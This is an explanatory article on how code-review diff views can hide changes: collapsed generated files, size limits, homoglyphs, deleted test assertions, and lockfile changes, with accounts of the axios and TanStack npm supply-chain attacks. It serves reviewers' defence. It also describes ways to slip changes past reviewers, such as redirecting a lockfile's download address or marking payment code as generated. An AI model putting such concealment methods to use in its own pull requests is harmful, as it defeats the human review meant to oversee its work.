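# Changes that ordinary diff views fail to surface

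## What does a diff view show, and where can a change escape notice?

A diff is a computed description of the differences between two versions of a set of files, usually presented as removed and added lines. The technique dates from the 1970s on Unix, and programmers still use it to check one another's work before it enters a shared project. They read the diff in a diff view, such as a page on GitHub or plain text in a terminal. The view may hide some of the changed text until the reader clicks to show it, and even a fully displayed diff does not show what the program will do after the change.

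On GitHub, a change usually arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of edits (GitLab calls it a merge request). The pull request keeps the description, diff, automatic checks and discussion together. The checks come from continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the project with the proposed change, runs its tests and reports whether they passed. A reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, an approval signals that the changes are ready to merge. A project can require approval before merging. An approval covers the whole pull request, including any file the reviewer never opened.

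A pull request may come from a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human input at each step. The reviewer may well be the first person to read the patch, and depends heavily on what the page displays.

### From snapshots to hunks

Many people picture a commit, a saved version in the version-control program Git, as a list of edits. Git actually stores snapshots. Git's introductory guide compares each commit to a picture of all the project's files at one moment, with a link to the earlier copy wherever a file has not changed. (Git does save disk space by recording some files as differences from others, as *do we think of git commits as diffs snapshots or histories* (2024) points out, but those are not the diffs a reviewer reads.)

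Git computes a diff only when someone asks for it, and GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) describes how. Git identifies each file's contents and each directory listing by a hash of those contents, so equal hashes mean equal contents. To compare two commits, Git starts at the top directory, skips every file and folder whose hashes match, and compares the remaining pairs of files line by line.

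When Git compares files line by line, there can be more than one way to match old lines to new ones. GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for the standard Unix diff program, gives the example of one file containing the lines a, b, c and another containing c, b, a. If the program matches the c lines, it reports that a and b were removed above c and that b and a were added below it. If it matches the b lines, it reports that c replaced a at the top and a replaced c at the bottom. Both results are correct, and each removes two lines and adds two. Diff programs look for a short set of changes and use shortcuts to find one quickly. Git uses the Myers algorithm by default, and its *diff-algorithm-option* lists three alternatives (minimal, patience and histogram), so two people with different settings can see the same edit displayed differently.

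A line-based diff also cannot show that a block has moved. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Black, a tool that formats Python code. The programmer moved a three-line block inside a condition and copied the same block into a second condition, but Git's diff shows four removed lines followed by thirteen added ones. The reader has to match lines by eye to find this much simpler explanation.

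Moving a whole file can also hide a change. Git doesn't record renames; it infers them by pairing a deleted file with an added one. Files with identical contents always match. Otherwise, Git looks for pairs that share more than half their lines, but it skips this slow comparison when a commit adds and deletes too many files. If someone moved a file and edited one part of it, the diff can then show a complete deletion and a complete addition, without distinguishing the edit from the unchanged text.

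### One changed line

Suppose an online shop computes its delivery charge with this Python function, the only thing in the file `shop.py`:

```python
def shipping(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

A developer changes `>` to `>=` on the third line. Git's diff looks like this, with invented identifiers:

```diff
diff --git a/shop.py b/shop.py
index 1a2b3c4..5d6e7f8 100644
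--- a/shop.py
+++ b/shop.py
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def shipping(total):
     fee = 5
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         fee = 0
     return fee
```

The first line names the file, with `a/` for the old side and `b/` for the new. According to Git's description of the format, the index line holds the identifiers of the two versions, followed by the file's mode, a number that encodes its type and permissions. The `---` and `+++` lines name the old and new files again.

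Everything from the `@@` line down is a hunk, a block of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it. In the `@@` line, `-1,5` means the hunk starts at line 1 of the old file and covers five lines, and `+1,5` means the same for the new file. In longer files, Git usually adds the name of the surrounding function after the second `@@`.

Below that, a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added line, and a space marks context, a line both versions share. The format has no symbol for an edited line, so changing one character produces a removed line and an added line. Git prints up to three lines of context on each side of a change unless the user asks for more. Here, that covers the entire function. If the same edit were in the middle of a 400-line function, the reader would see only six of its unchanged lines.

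The diff shows exactly which lines differ, but the reader has to work out how the program's behavior will change. That is easy enough here, since an order of exactly 50 used to cost 5 to deliver and now costs nothing. But suppose a second file, `report.py`, estimates the month's delivery income by counting every order of 50 or less as a paid delivery. Nobody edited `report.py`, so it does not appear in the diff, and its estimates will now be too high. The diff is still accurate, because Git only compared two pieces of text, which doesn't require running or interpreting the program.

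GitHub lists changed files alphabetically and shows additions in green and removals in red. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10.2% of reviewers considered alphabetical order optimal.

GitHub compares the newest commit on the proposed branch with the last commit that branch shares with the main branch. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains that this keeps the diff focused on what the pull request introduces. If GitHub compared the newest versions of both branches, colleagues' recent work would look like part of the proposal. However, the diff doesn't show the reviewer what other people have merged into the main branch since that shared commit, although the finished program will contain both sets of edits.

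### Four kinds of gap

A change can escape notice in four ways, and the delivery function is enough to illustrate them.

The page may not display the change. Say the shop's project includes a minified copy of its browser code, which customers' browsers run. That copy is a generated file, meaning that a program produces it from other files. If the maintainers mark it as generated in a settings file called `.gitattributes`, GitHub collapses it by default, showing its name but hiding its changes until the reader opens it. Size limits can also keep a diff off the page, according to GitHub's *Branches*.

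A diff view can also display a change whose old and new versions look alike. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that most fonts draw exactly like the Latin e. If somebody retypes `fee = 0` with that letter, Python treats the result as a new variable. The real `fee` stays at 5, and every customer pays for delivery. Git marks the old line as removed and the new one as added, but the reviewer sees two lines that look the same. Characters that look like other characters are called homoglyphs.

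Some changes are easy to read in a diff but also easy to misjudge. The shop's tests might include the line `assert shipping(50) == 5`. This is an assertion, a statement that fails if the program's actual behaviour differs from the expected behaviour. The new `>=` would make it fail, and CI would report the failure. If the author deletes the assertion in the same pull request, CI passes, and the deletion appears as one red line in a test file next to a green tick. The deletion may be legitimate if the shop decided to offer free delivery at 50, but the two snapshots don't record what anyone intended.

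The problem with `report.py` is a non-local effect, a change in the behaviour of code that nobody edited. Reviewers have long found such effects hard to understand. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) summarises work by Tao and colleagues, who found that reviewers grasp the reason for a change fairly easily but struggle more with how it relates to the rest of the codebase.

Gyawali and colleagues also went through 15 pull requests by hand and identified the functions a reader must look at to understand the function that calls them. Of 110 such functions, 58 were in a different file from their caller. This is decent evidence that a file-by-file page scatters related changes, though the sample is small and one author made the judgements. It is not evidence about `report.py`, because all 110 functions were inside the diff and the study followed calls made by changed code. `report.py`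 is unchanged code that shares an assumption with the changed code.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) measured how often reviewers point authors to existing code outside the change. This was more common in larger repositories for both human and agent authors. The agents' excess over humans was largest in small repositories and undetectable in large ones. One might expect agents' non-local problems to be worst in large projects instead, since an agent probably sees a smaller part of a large project than a regular contributor does. The counts include only cases where a reviewer noticed something to point to, so they don't measure what reviewers overlooked.

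It is useful to distinguish the four gaps because they need different remedies. A reviewer can open a collapsed file with one click. Careful reading won't expose a good homoglyph, so a program has to look for it. The reviewer needs to ask why the assertion was deleted, and for `report.py` somebody has to search the rest of the project or run it. GitHub's *Giving reviews* also says that thorough reviews "go beyond reading the diff top to bottom".

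### Why hide anything at all?

Given all this, it is tempting to conclude that a review page should simply display everything. I̶t̶ would be a bad trade.

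## When does a review page collapse, cut off or omit a changed file?

A browser has to build every line of a diff it displays, and some pull requests run to millions of lines. GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant* reports that, before a recent redesign, a single page could in extreme cases take more than 1 GB of memory and become too sluggish to use.

If a developer adds one outside package to a project, a program may rewrite thousands of lines in the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project uses. Besides the problem of speed, having to scroll past all of that would probably make a reviewer read the hand-written code less carefully.

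So review sites collapse files that look machine-written, whatever their length, and they limit how much of any diff they load, whoever wrote it.

### Files that look machine-written

GitHub collapses files that match the rules for generated files in Linguist, the open-source library it uses to identify each file's language. The rules cover the lockfiles of many package managers, project files from editors such as Xcode and IntelliJ, the `node_modules` folder, and third-party Go packages that a project keeps in its own repository. The code in `node_modules` and these Go packages is largely written by people outside the project rather than generated.

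Code-hosting sites differ on whether diffs show third-party code copied into a project. Linguist has a separate label for this code, "vendored", which removes files from the language statistics but leaves them visible in diffs. Forgejo, which organisations install to run their own code-hosting site, omits vendored files from diffs as well as from the statistics, according to Forgejo's *Programming language detection*.

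Some rules check only a file's name, while others look inside it for signs such as a comment stating that a program wrote it. The comment can be misleading. Some generators write the outline of a file, put their notice at the top and leave developers to fill in the logic by hand. GitHub may then collapse the file that contains the main work of the pull request. Maintainers can correct this in `.gitattributes`:

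```
search/index.json    linguist-generated
api/resolvers.go     -linguist-generated
```

The first rule marks a file as generated, and the minus sign in the second removes that label. Some projects use the second kind of rule to keep a lockfile visible in diffs. One part of the Rust compiler has a `.gitattributes` file whose only rule stops GitHub from treating `Cargo.lock` as generated.

GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* also lists files that the site collapses by default because they rarely need review, including lockfiles, minified JavaScript and CSS (code that a program has shortened to as few characters as possible) and generated Go code. Maintainers can add or remove files with the `gitlab-generated` attribute. In GitLab's *Some generated files are not collapsed by default*, a user reports that the site collapsed some files covered by a rule but displayed others, although Git confirmed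 that the attribute applied to those too. This fault only makes the reader scroll more.

In Atlassian's Bitbucket, repository administrators enter these rules as patterns on a settings page, not in the project's files. Atlassian's *Exclude files from pull request diffs* explains that a matching file stays in the list of changed files, but its contents don't appear in the diff.

### Can a pull request hide its own files?

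Suppose a pull request edits the payment code and also adds a `.gitattributes` rule that marks everything in `src/payments/` as generated. If the rule took effect immediately, the author could collapse the files that most need reading.

On GitLab, a merge request that adds a collapse rule shouldn't be able to hide its own files. GitLab instructs maintainers to merge a new rule into the default branch, after which merge requests across the project follow it. The test instructions in *Collapse generated files*, the merge request that introduced the feature, use the same order. The tester puts the rule in the target branch, then opens a merge request that edits a matching file. On Bitbucket, a pull request can't hide its own files this way because it can't edit the settings page.

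GitHub's instructions for `linguist-generated` don't specify whether a diff follows the `.gitattributes` file on the default branch or the one on the proposed branch. GitHub's *About repository languages* ties updates to the default branch, but only for language statistics. A team can use a scratch repository to test this in a few minutes, by opening one pull request that adds a rule and edits a matching file. Until then, it is safer to assume that a new rule may affect the pull request that adds it, and to look for `.gitattributes` in the file list before reading anything else.

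Even GitLab's order of events protects only the merge request that introduces the rule. Someone could add `src/payments/` to a plausible list of build folders, wait for a maintainer to merge it, and edit the payment code a week later. The later diff would arrive already collapsed, with no sign of who decided that or when. A reviewer therefore needs to ask of each new rule whether a program really writes all the files it matches. (Git has attributes of its own too, including one that makes text display as binary.)

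### Limits on size

A site may also leave a file unloaded if the diff is too big. The table compares the limits in GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. GitLab's figures are the defaults for copies that organisations run themselves. GitLab starts to collapse files at 10% of its maximum values, which gives the figures of 5,000 lines, 20 KB and 100 files.

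| | GitHub | GitLab | Atlassian's Bitbucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads without a click | 400 lines and 20 KB per file | Less than 5,000 lines, 20 KB and 100 files | No separate figure |
| Most for one file | 20,000 lines or 500 KB | No separate figure | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB |
| Most for the whole diff | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | 50,000 lines or 200 KB | 8,000 changed lines |
| Most files | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
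| Past the maximum | The excess doesn't appear | "Too large", with no way to expand | Files load one at a time |

The bottom row matters most because, past the maximum, the review pages on GitHub and GitLab have no way to display the remaining changes, yet a reader can still approve them. A reader who notices a collapsed file can open it, and a large pull request on Bitbucket mainly requires extra clicks.

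GitLab's 200 KB limit probably applies to each file separately, although GitLab defines it as the size of the entire diff. Under that definition, a 50,000-line diff would have room for only about four characters per line. An administrator can raise the maximums to 500 KB, 3,000 files and 100,000 lines, except on GitLab.com, where GitLab sets them itself.

A very small edit can exceed the byte limits. A minified file is often one very long line, and a diff contains the whole old line and the whole new one. Changing one character in a 260 KB line therefore produces a 520 KB diff, which GitHub won't load because its limit for a single file is 500 KB.

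The limits also change over time. GitHub's *Limits for viewing content and diffs in a repository*, written for an older version of its self-hosted software, lists a limit of 1 MB per file, twice the current one.

Git itself doesn't apply the sites' display limits, so the dependable way round them is to fetch the proposed branch and compare it on one's own computer. If the branch is called `new-client`, this command lists every changed file with its count of added and removed lines:

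```sh
git diff --numstat origin/main...origin/new-client
```

The three dots make Git start from the last commit the two branches share, as GitHub does. If the command lists more files than the review page, the page has left some out. Running the command again without `--numstat` prints the full diff.

GitLab also hides a file once a reviewer ticks it as viewed, and shows it again only if its contents change or the reviewer clears the tick. The file stays hidden if a later commit changes another file it depends on, even though the hidden file may now behave differently.

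### What a 6,000-line pull request looks like at first

In an invented example, a coding agent connects an online shop to a delivery company's tracking service and submits a pull request with 6,000 changed lines. The pull request includes a generated client, which is code for talking to the service that a program produced from the delivery company's interface description. The maintainers have marked the client's folder as generated. The pull request also includes twelve smaller files, none of them near a limit.

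| Part of the pull request | Changed lines | On GitHub at first |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | 3,800 | Collapsed as generated |
| Generated client | 900 | Collapsed as generated |
| One long source file | 620 | Collapsed because it exceeds 400 lines |
| Twelve other files | 680 | Displayed |

Only 680 of the 6,000 lines, about 11%, appear without a click. This figure overstates the problem, because programs generated 4,700 of the lines and few reviewers would want to read them. But of the 1,300 lines the agent wrote directly, only 52% are visible at first. The rest are in the longest file, which may well contain the feature's main logic. GitHub's size limit applies regardless of a file's importance, and a big new feature tends to produce at least one long file.

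GitLab would probably collapse the long file too, because 620 lines at 40 characters each come to about 25 KB, above the 20 KB threshold. The lockfile alone has more than 2,000 changed lines, so Bitbucket would switch to loading files one at a time unless an administrator had excluded the lockfile.

A sensible reviewer would open the long source file first. The generated client and the lockfile need other checks, because reading 4,700 lines of machine-generated text is slow and error-prone.

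### GitHub's redesigned page

In January 2026, GitHub began making its redesigned "Files changed" page the default for everyone, with an option to switch back. The redesign had been in preview for months, during which what a reviewer saw could depend on which page they used. In December 2025, GitHub announced that the new page now "appropriately respected" the `linguist-generated` attribute, but did not explain how the page had handled it before. The same update fixed a bug that could stop a file's diff from loading properly if its path contained unusual characters, such as a comma.

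The new page has a mode for diffs longer than about 10,000 lines, including unchanged context, in which the browser keeps only the part on screen and replaces it as the reader scrolls. GitHub found that this cut memory use to about a tenth, and that the page responded to clicks in 40 to 80 milliseconds instead of 275 to 700 or more. However, the browser's tools work only on the text it is holding. When GitHub introduced the mode as an experiment, it warned that searching the page, selecting all the text, printing and some browser extensions might not work as expected.

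The serious problem is that the browser's search can miss code. A reviewer with 15,000 lines to check might press Ctrl+F and look for `eval(`, a call that runs text as code and that attackers often use. If the browser finds no matches, the reviewer may reasonably conclude that the pull request doesn't contain the call, but the browser has searched only about a screenful. Collapsed files cause the same problem on pull requests of any size. GitHub's *Improved pull request files changed February 5 updates* (2026) specifies that only the largest pull requests use the special mode, so ordinary ones should still be searchable once every file is open. For the largest, searching the diff in a terminal is more reliable.

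The new page's file limit is less clear. GitHub's *Pull request files changed public preview experience September 11 updates* (2025) announced a mode that shows one file at a time and raised the limit from 300 files to 1,000. GitHub called the mode an experiment and released it more slowly than usual. GitHub's documentation still gives the limit as 300. The default page may have kept the higher limit, but a reviewer with 500 changed files can't count on that and would do well to compare the page's file list with Git's.

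### Missing files in research data

Most of GitHub's limits also affect its API, which other programs use to fetch data from the site. A program that collects pull requests this way may receive an incomplete list of files and continue without detecting the omission.

This matters for research on coding agents, much of which relies on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents have written on GitHub. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that 117,292 of its pull requests lacked file-level data. The share without this data rose from zero in January 2025 to more than 30% by October and 65.64% by March 2026. They attribute the loss to GitHub's API, which omits file changes for exceptionally large pull requests. They tried to recover the missing file names from the text of the patches, but the patches were also missing.

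The details don't support reading the 65.64% as the share of agents' pull requests that are too big for GitHub to display. Among merged pull requests from June and July 2025, 5,015 out of 26,870 had no usable file data. Claude Code produced 5,004 of those, which was 94.5% of its pull requests in the sample, and the other five agents produced the remaining 11. Claude Code may write larger patches than the other agents, but it is hard to believe that size alone would affect nearly all of its patches and almost none of theirs.

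Soualhi and Suleiman also used MOSAIC-3M, a dataset that covers the same two months and has usable file data for 903 of Claude Code's pull requests. Across all authors, they had to discard only 62 of 5,206 pull requests from it. Size limits may explain some of AIDev's losses, but a fault in collecting Claude Code's data seems at least as likely.

Whatever the cause, the gaps can badly distort a result. Soualhi and Suleiman measured how often agents edit application code and deployment files in the same pull request. For Claude Code, the rate was 17.87% in the 291 pull requests that remained in AIDev and 6.09% in MOSAIC-3M. They attribute the higher figure to the missing data and rely on MOSAIC-3M for that agent.

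GitHub reports the number of changed files in each pull request separately from the list of files. For MOSAIC-3M, Soualhi and Suleiman compared the two and dropped 56 pull requests whose file list was too short. Any script that reads pull requests through the API could make the same comparison and at least warn its users when files are missing from the list.

### Regenerating a file to check it

A reviewer doesn't need to read the 900 lines of the generated client if a machine can confirm that they came from the generator. CI can run the generator again on the proposed version of the project and compare the result with the files in the pull request. For a client in `src/client`, the job might run these commands, where `generate-client` is whatever the project calls its generator:

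```sh
rm -rf src/client
npm run generate-client
git add --all
git diff --cached --exit-code
```

The job deletes the old client, creates a new one, tells Git to include every added, changed or deleted file, and fails if anything differs from the submitted version. The deletion is easy to leave out, but without it the generator would overwrite its own files and leave any others in place, so somebody could add a hand-written file to the collapsed folder and the check would still pass.

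If the check passes, the client is what this generator produces from these inputs. The reviewer can then concentrate on the inputs (the interface description and the generator's settings and version), which are usually much shorter than the client. The check won't catch a malicious or faulty generator, because it produces the same bad output both times. If the project installs its generator as a package, the lockfile records which version to use, and the lockfile is probably collapsed as well. The pull request could also change the CI job that runs the check.

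The method also fails when a generator is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different output from the same input. It might write the current time or the path of the developer's home folder into each file, or list items in an order that varies between runs. CI then reports differences that nobody introduced, and developers soon ignore the failures. The best solution is to remove the variation, for instance by giving the generator a fixed time and running it in the same container everywhere. Some teams instead configure the comparison to skip lines that look like timestamps. This is quicker to set up, but a careless pattern may also skip code.

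If CI always installs the latest generator version, the check can start failing on pull requests unrelated to the client, so a project needs to pin the version and upgrade it deliberately. An upgrade may rewrite thousands of lines, and the check will pass because the files match the new generator's output, even if that output is bad. It helps to put the upgrade in its own pull request, with the inputs unchanged, so that every difference in the client comes from the upgrade. The reviewer can then read a sample and rely on tests for the rest.

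Files that a generator creates and people then complete by hand can't go through this check, because regenerating them would erase the hand-written part. Their `linguist-generated` label should be removed so that they appear in the normal diff.

A project can also leave generated files out of Git, which GitHub recommends to keep repositories small. The build then regenerates the client each time, so nobody can hide a hand edit in a committed copy. But everyone who builds the project needs a working generator, and when an upgrade changes the client's behaviour, reviewers no longer have a diff of the client to check.

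## What can a lockfile change bring in that the diff does not show?

Most projects use a large amount of code from packages that other people wrote. Their Git repositories list these packages but don't contain the code. When somebody installs a project, a package manager reads the lists and downloads the code from a registry, a server that hosts published packages. The standard package manager for JavaScript is npm, and its registry is also called npm.

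Developers write the manifest (`package.json`), which lists the packages they want and the range of versions they will accept. npm writes the lockfile (`package-lock.json`), which records the exact versions of those packages and of indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need.

A lockfile can change in ways that don't follow from the manifest. Also, a reviewer who reads every line of the lockfile still sees only names and numbers, because the project's diffs don't include the code of a new package version.

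### One lockfile entry

Suppose the online shop uses an invented package called `parcel-status`. Its lockfile entry might look like this, with a shortened checksum:

```json
"node_modules/parcel-status": {
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.org/parcel-status/-/parcel-status-2.4.1.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-Zk3vT0...Q==",
  "license": "MIT",
  "dependencies": {
    "date-words": "^1.3.0"
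  }
}
```

npm's *package-lock.json* defines the fields. `version` is the exact version, and `resolved` is the address the package came from. `integrity` is a checksum, a hash of the downloaded file that lets npm tell whether a later download matches the first one.

The `dependencies` field lists the packages `parcel-status` itself needs. The range `^1.3.0` accepts any version of `date-words` from 1.3.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The version npm picked is in a separate entry, which may be hundreds of lines away.

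If a package runs its own program during installation, npm adds another line, `"hasInstallScript": true`. The line is easy to scroll past, but it means the package may run code before anyone starts the shop's program.

### Which list does the installer follow?

If npm used only the manifest, two people who installed the shop a week apart could get different code, because a new version within the accepted range might have come out in between. A lockfile gives them the same versions, but it also lets whoever edits it choose what everyone else installs.

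*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares seven package managers using their source code, their documentation and trials on sample projects. The table gives the results.

| | Follows the lockfile by default | If the manifest conflicts with it | Checksums | Download address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Yes | Picks new versions, but `npm ci` fails | Yes | Yes |
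| pnpm (JavaScript) | Yes | Picks new versions, but fails with `--frozen-lockfile` | Yes | No |
| Cargo (Rust) | Only with `--locked` or `--frozen` | Picks new versions, but fails with those options | Yes | Yes |
| Poetry (Python) | Yes | Fails | Yes | No |
| Pipenv (Python) | Only with `--deploy` or `pipenv sync` | Picks new versions, but fails with those options | Yes | No |
| Gradle (Java) | Yes, if there is one | Fails | No | No |
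| Go | Yes | One file does both jobs | Yes | In the package name |

The Cargo row seems too harsh. `cargo install`, which downloads and builds a finished program, ignores the lockfile, but `cargo build`, which developers run on their own project, keeps the locked versions as long as they satisfy the manifest.

Many Java projects have no lockfile to review. *Maven-Lockfile* (Schmid, Lundell and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3 of the 323 Gradle projects in its sample had committed one, and that Maven, the other main Java tool, has no lockfile of its own. Without a lockfile, an indirect dependency can change between two builds even though nobody has edited a file, so no diff shows the change to a reviewer.

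### Lockfile changes that the manifest doesn't explain

A lockfile often changes for good reasons while the manifest stays the same, such as when a bot upgrades an indirect dependency to fix a security hole. One npm developer told Gamage and colleagues that when an installation goes wrong, people mostly delete the lockfile and the downloaded packages and start again. npm then resolves every version afresh, so a pull request about something else may contain hundreds of changed lockfile entries.

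Reviewers get used to lockfile changes, and review pages collapse lockfiles anyway. Liran Tal's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019), published by the security company Snyk, shows how an attacker could exploit this. It describes a pull request that added well-known packages at valid versions. Far down in the lockfile, the pull request also changed the download source of one existing package, so that the installer would fetch Tal's altered copy. This change did not appear in the manifest.

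The checksum does not prevent this kind of tampering, because it is in the same file as the address and an attacker can change both. Tal's attack is more limited against a library, because the package manager ignores the library's own lockfile when another project installs the library. A tampered lockfile therefore mainly endangers the people who work on the library. In an application such as the shop, it can affect everything the team builds and runs.

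Gamage and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, nine of whom commit lockfiles. All five who used npm or pnpm found the files too long and hard to read. A Poetry user saw little value in reviewing the diff. Most of those who commit lockfiles said they review package names, addresses, versions and the number of indirect dependencies. Nobody checked the checksums by eye, which is reasonable, since a person can't tell a good one from a bad one.

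Both Cargo developers who commit lockfiles do better by regenerating the file on their own machines before accepting a change. One repeats the contributor's edit to the manifest and checks that the lockfile changes in the same way. The other copies the contributor's version and runs `cargo update`, in case the change hides something malicious. The first method is more precise, because `cargo update` moves every package to the newest version the manifest allows and can produce differences unrelated to the contributor's change. Two people are too few to show how common the habit is, and Cargo lockfiles are easier to read than npm's.

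### One changed line, five packages

Suppose a coding agent upgrades `parcel-status` from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 by editing one line of the manifest. The new version needs two more packages, and each of those needs another. All names and figures are invented.

| Package | Needed by | Lines of code new to the project |
|---|---|---|
| `parcel-status` 2.5.0 | The shop | 310 |
| `retry-calls` | `parcel-status` | 600 |
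| `tiny-xml` | `parcel-status` | 5,200 |
| `wait-for` | `retry-calls` | 90 |
| `char-table` | `tiny-xml` | 2,100 |

The reviewer first sees two lines, the old version number in red and the new one in green. Opening the lockfile shows another 42 lines, 30 for the four new entries and 12 for edits to existing ones. A reviewer who opens every file therefore reads 44 lines, all of them names, numbers and punctuation. After the merge, the shop installs 8,300 lines of code that it didn't have before, none of which appear in the pull request.

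A real attack in March 2026 used an upgrade that looked much like this one. It targeted axios, a popular package for requesting data over the web. According to Datadog Security Labs, 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios. Many projects therefore install it without naming it in their manifest.

According to the lead maintainer's own account, quoted at length in Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, the attacker posed as a company founder, invited him to a video meeting and got him to install malware. That gave the attacker his npm credentials. Axios 1.14.1 appeared on npm at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second malicious version, 0.30.4, followed at around 01:00. Users soon reported the problem, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

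In *Axios compromised*, Meenakshi S L and Raj (2026) compared axios 1.14.1 with the clean 1.14.0. The attacker had changed only axios's manifest, adding one line that listed the package `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency. Axios never used the package, which was there to run an install script that downloaded malware.

If a pull request had upgraded axios that night, its lockfile would have shown a new version number, a new checksum and one unfamiliar package. The download addresses would have been npm's, and the checksums would have been correct. The best clue was probably the `hasInstallScript` line on a package whose name suggested that it only did cryptography. Checking GitHub wouldn't have revealed the added dependency, because the attacker published straight to npm and the axios repository had no commit or tag for 1.14.1.

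### Has anyone else reviewed the code?

Few teams read their dependencies' code, so they rely on someone else having reviewed it. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) tried to measure how often that happens. They took up to ten recent updates of each of the thousand most downloaded packages in four registries and traced the changed lines back to commits on GitHub. They counted a commit as reviewed if it showed signs that a second person was involved, such as a GitHub review or a merge by someone other than the author.

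In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had passed such a review. Only 11.0% of updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% had no review at all. The results differed greatly between registries:

| Registry | Median share of changed code reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 48.9% |

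The measure is generous because it counts a merge by a second person as review, and somebody can merge a pull request without reading it. Such merges accounted for 31.5% of the commits counted as reviewed. The measure may be too strict for npm, where many authors write in TypeScript and publish JavaScript generated from it, which the researchers couldn't trace to a commit. They repeated the calculation for 3,947 npm updates without this problem and still got only 6.1%, but projects that use TypeScript may review more. The data dates from 2021, and habits may have changed since. Even so, the error would have to be very large for review of npm packages to be normal practice.

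In 34.7% of the npm updates, the published package contained at least one file that wasn't in the repository at the commit tagged for that release. Most of these files were probably build output, but someone who reads the repository may not be reading the code that npm will install. A missing tag, as with axios 1.14.1, is only weak evidence of a problem by itself. Imtiaz and Williams couldn't find a matching tag for 17% of the updates they selected and had to drop them.

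### Regenerating the lockfile

A reviewer can use npm to test whether the manifest explains the new lockfile. With the proposed branch checked out, the commands are:

```sh
git restore --source="$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)" package-lock.json
npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts
git diff --exit-code HEAD -- package-lock.json
```

The first command restores the lockfile from before the pull request. The second has npm update it to match the proposed manifest, without installing packages or running their scripts. The third compares the result with the lockfile the author submitted.

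This catches the kind of edit Tal described. It also produces false alarms when a package has released a new version since the author ran npm, or when the author deliberately upgraded an indirect dependency. In the second case, the reviewer needs to run the same command the author used. Teams can automate the work with a tool like the one Schmid and colleagues built for Maven, which regenerates the lockfile whenever a pull request changes it and commits the new version. However, this may overwrite a suspicious edit without anyone asking why it was there.

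Regenerating the lockfile and comparing it with the submitted one does not detect a malicious release. During the three hours when the malicious axios release was available, npm would have chosen the same version and written the same checksum, so the comparison would have passed.

### What does a valid checksum prove?

A checksum reliably detects that a file has changed. Schmid and colleagues repackaged one of their project's dependencies so that only the timestamps inside it differed. Their tool reported the mismatch, while the project's own tests passed with the altered file. But a malicious file also has a valid checksum, so a match shows only that the download is the same file as before.

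The same is true of provenance, a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. It would have helped with axios, because the malicious 1.14.1 release lacked the record that normal releases had. Six weeks later, an attacker exploited a mistake in the build system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, to publish malicious versions of 42 of its packages. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that these releases were signed and had provenance. The record was accurate, since the project's own system had published them.

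### Restricting sources and install scripts

After his experiment, Tal wrote a program called lockfile-lint, which CI can run to reject any package address that doesn't use HTTPS or whose host isn't on an approved list. It takes seconds and needs no human attention. It can't catch axios 1.14.1, because that version came from npm's official registry. It can also miss a change of registry, because npm replaces `registry.npmjs.org` in a lockfile with whichever registry the project's settings name. Reviewers should therefore also look for edits to `.npmrc`, which holds those settings.

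npm itself became stricter in July 2026. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, version 12 no longer fetches packages from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it. The announcement doesn't cover the case of an ordinary registry package whose address somebody has edited in the lockfile, so it seems wise to keep the linter.

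Version 12 also stops running dependencies' install scripts by default. Developers approve the scripts they trust, and according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm records the approvals in `package.json`. This helps reviewers because a new permission now appears in a short file that people actually read. The new default would have blocked the axios malware, which depended on an install script, but it won't stop malicious code in the package itself, which runs as soon as the program loads the package.

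GitHub, which runs npm, also expects that from around January 2027, access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish packages directly. This will make stolen tokens less useful, but it wouldn't have prevented the TanStack attack, which didn't need a stolen token to publish the packages.

### Dependency summaries and waiting periods

A dependency-review tool can summarize a lockfile change for the reviewer. For the `parcel-status` upgrade, it could replace 42 lines with a note that one package changed and four are new. Some developers in the lockfile study used Dependabot or Black Duck, which compare the locked packages, including indirect dependencies, with lists of known vulnerabilities. This works well for documented problems, but a new malicious release isn't on any list until somebody has noticed it.

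A package manager can refuse to install versions younger than a set age, which gives people time to notice malicious ones. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of axios. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, pnpm introduced a 24-hour wait by default in April 2026. npm has had the option since February, but it is off by default.

The wait also delays urgent security fixes. npm has added a list of exceptions and a warning for when the wait blocks a fix. Waiting only helps if somebody finds the malware before the wait ends, and an attacker can make the malware lie dormant for a week. It still seems the most worthwhile of these checks, since most upgrades aren't urgent and it takes no effort from the reviewer.

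### Reading the missing diff

None of these measures shows the reviewer the new code, but npm can. This command downloads two published versions and compares them:

```sh
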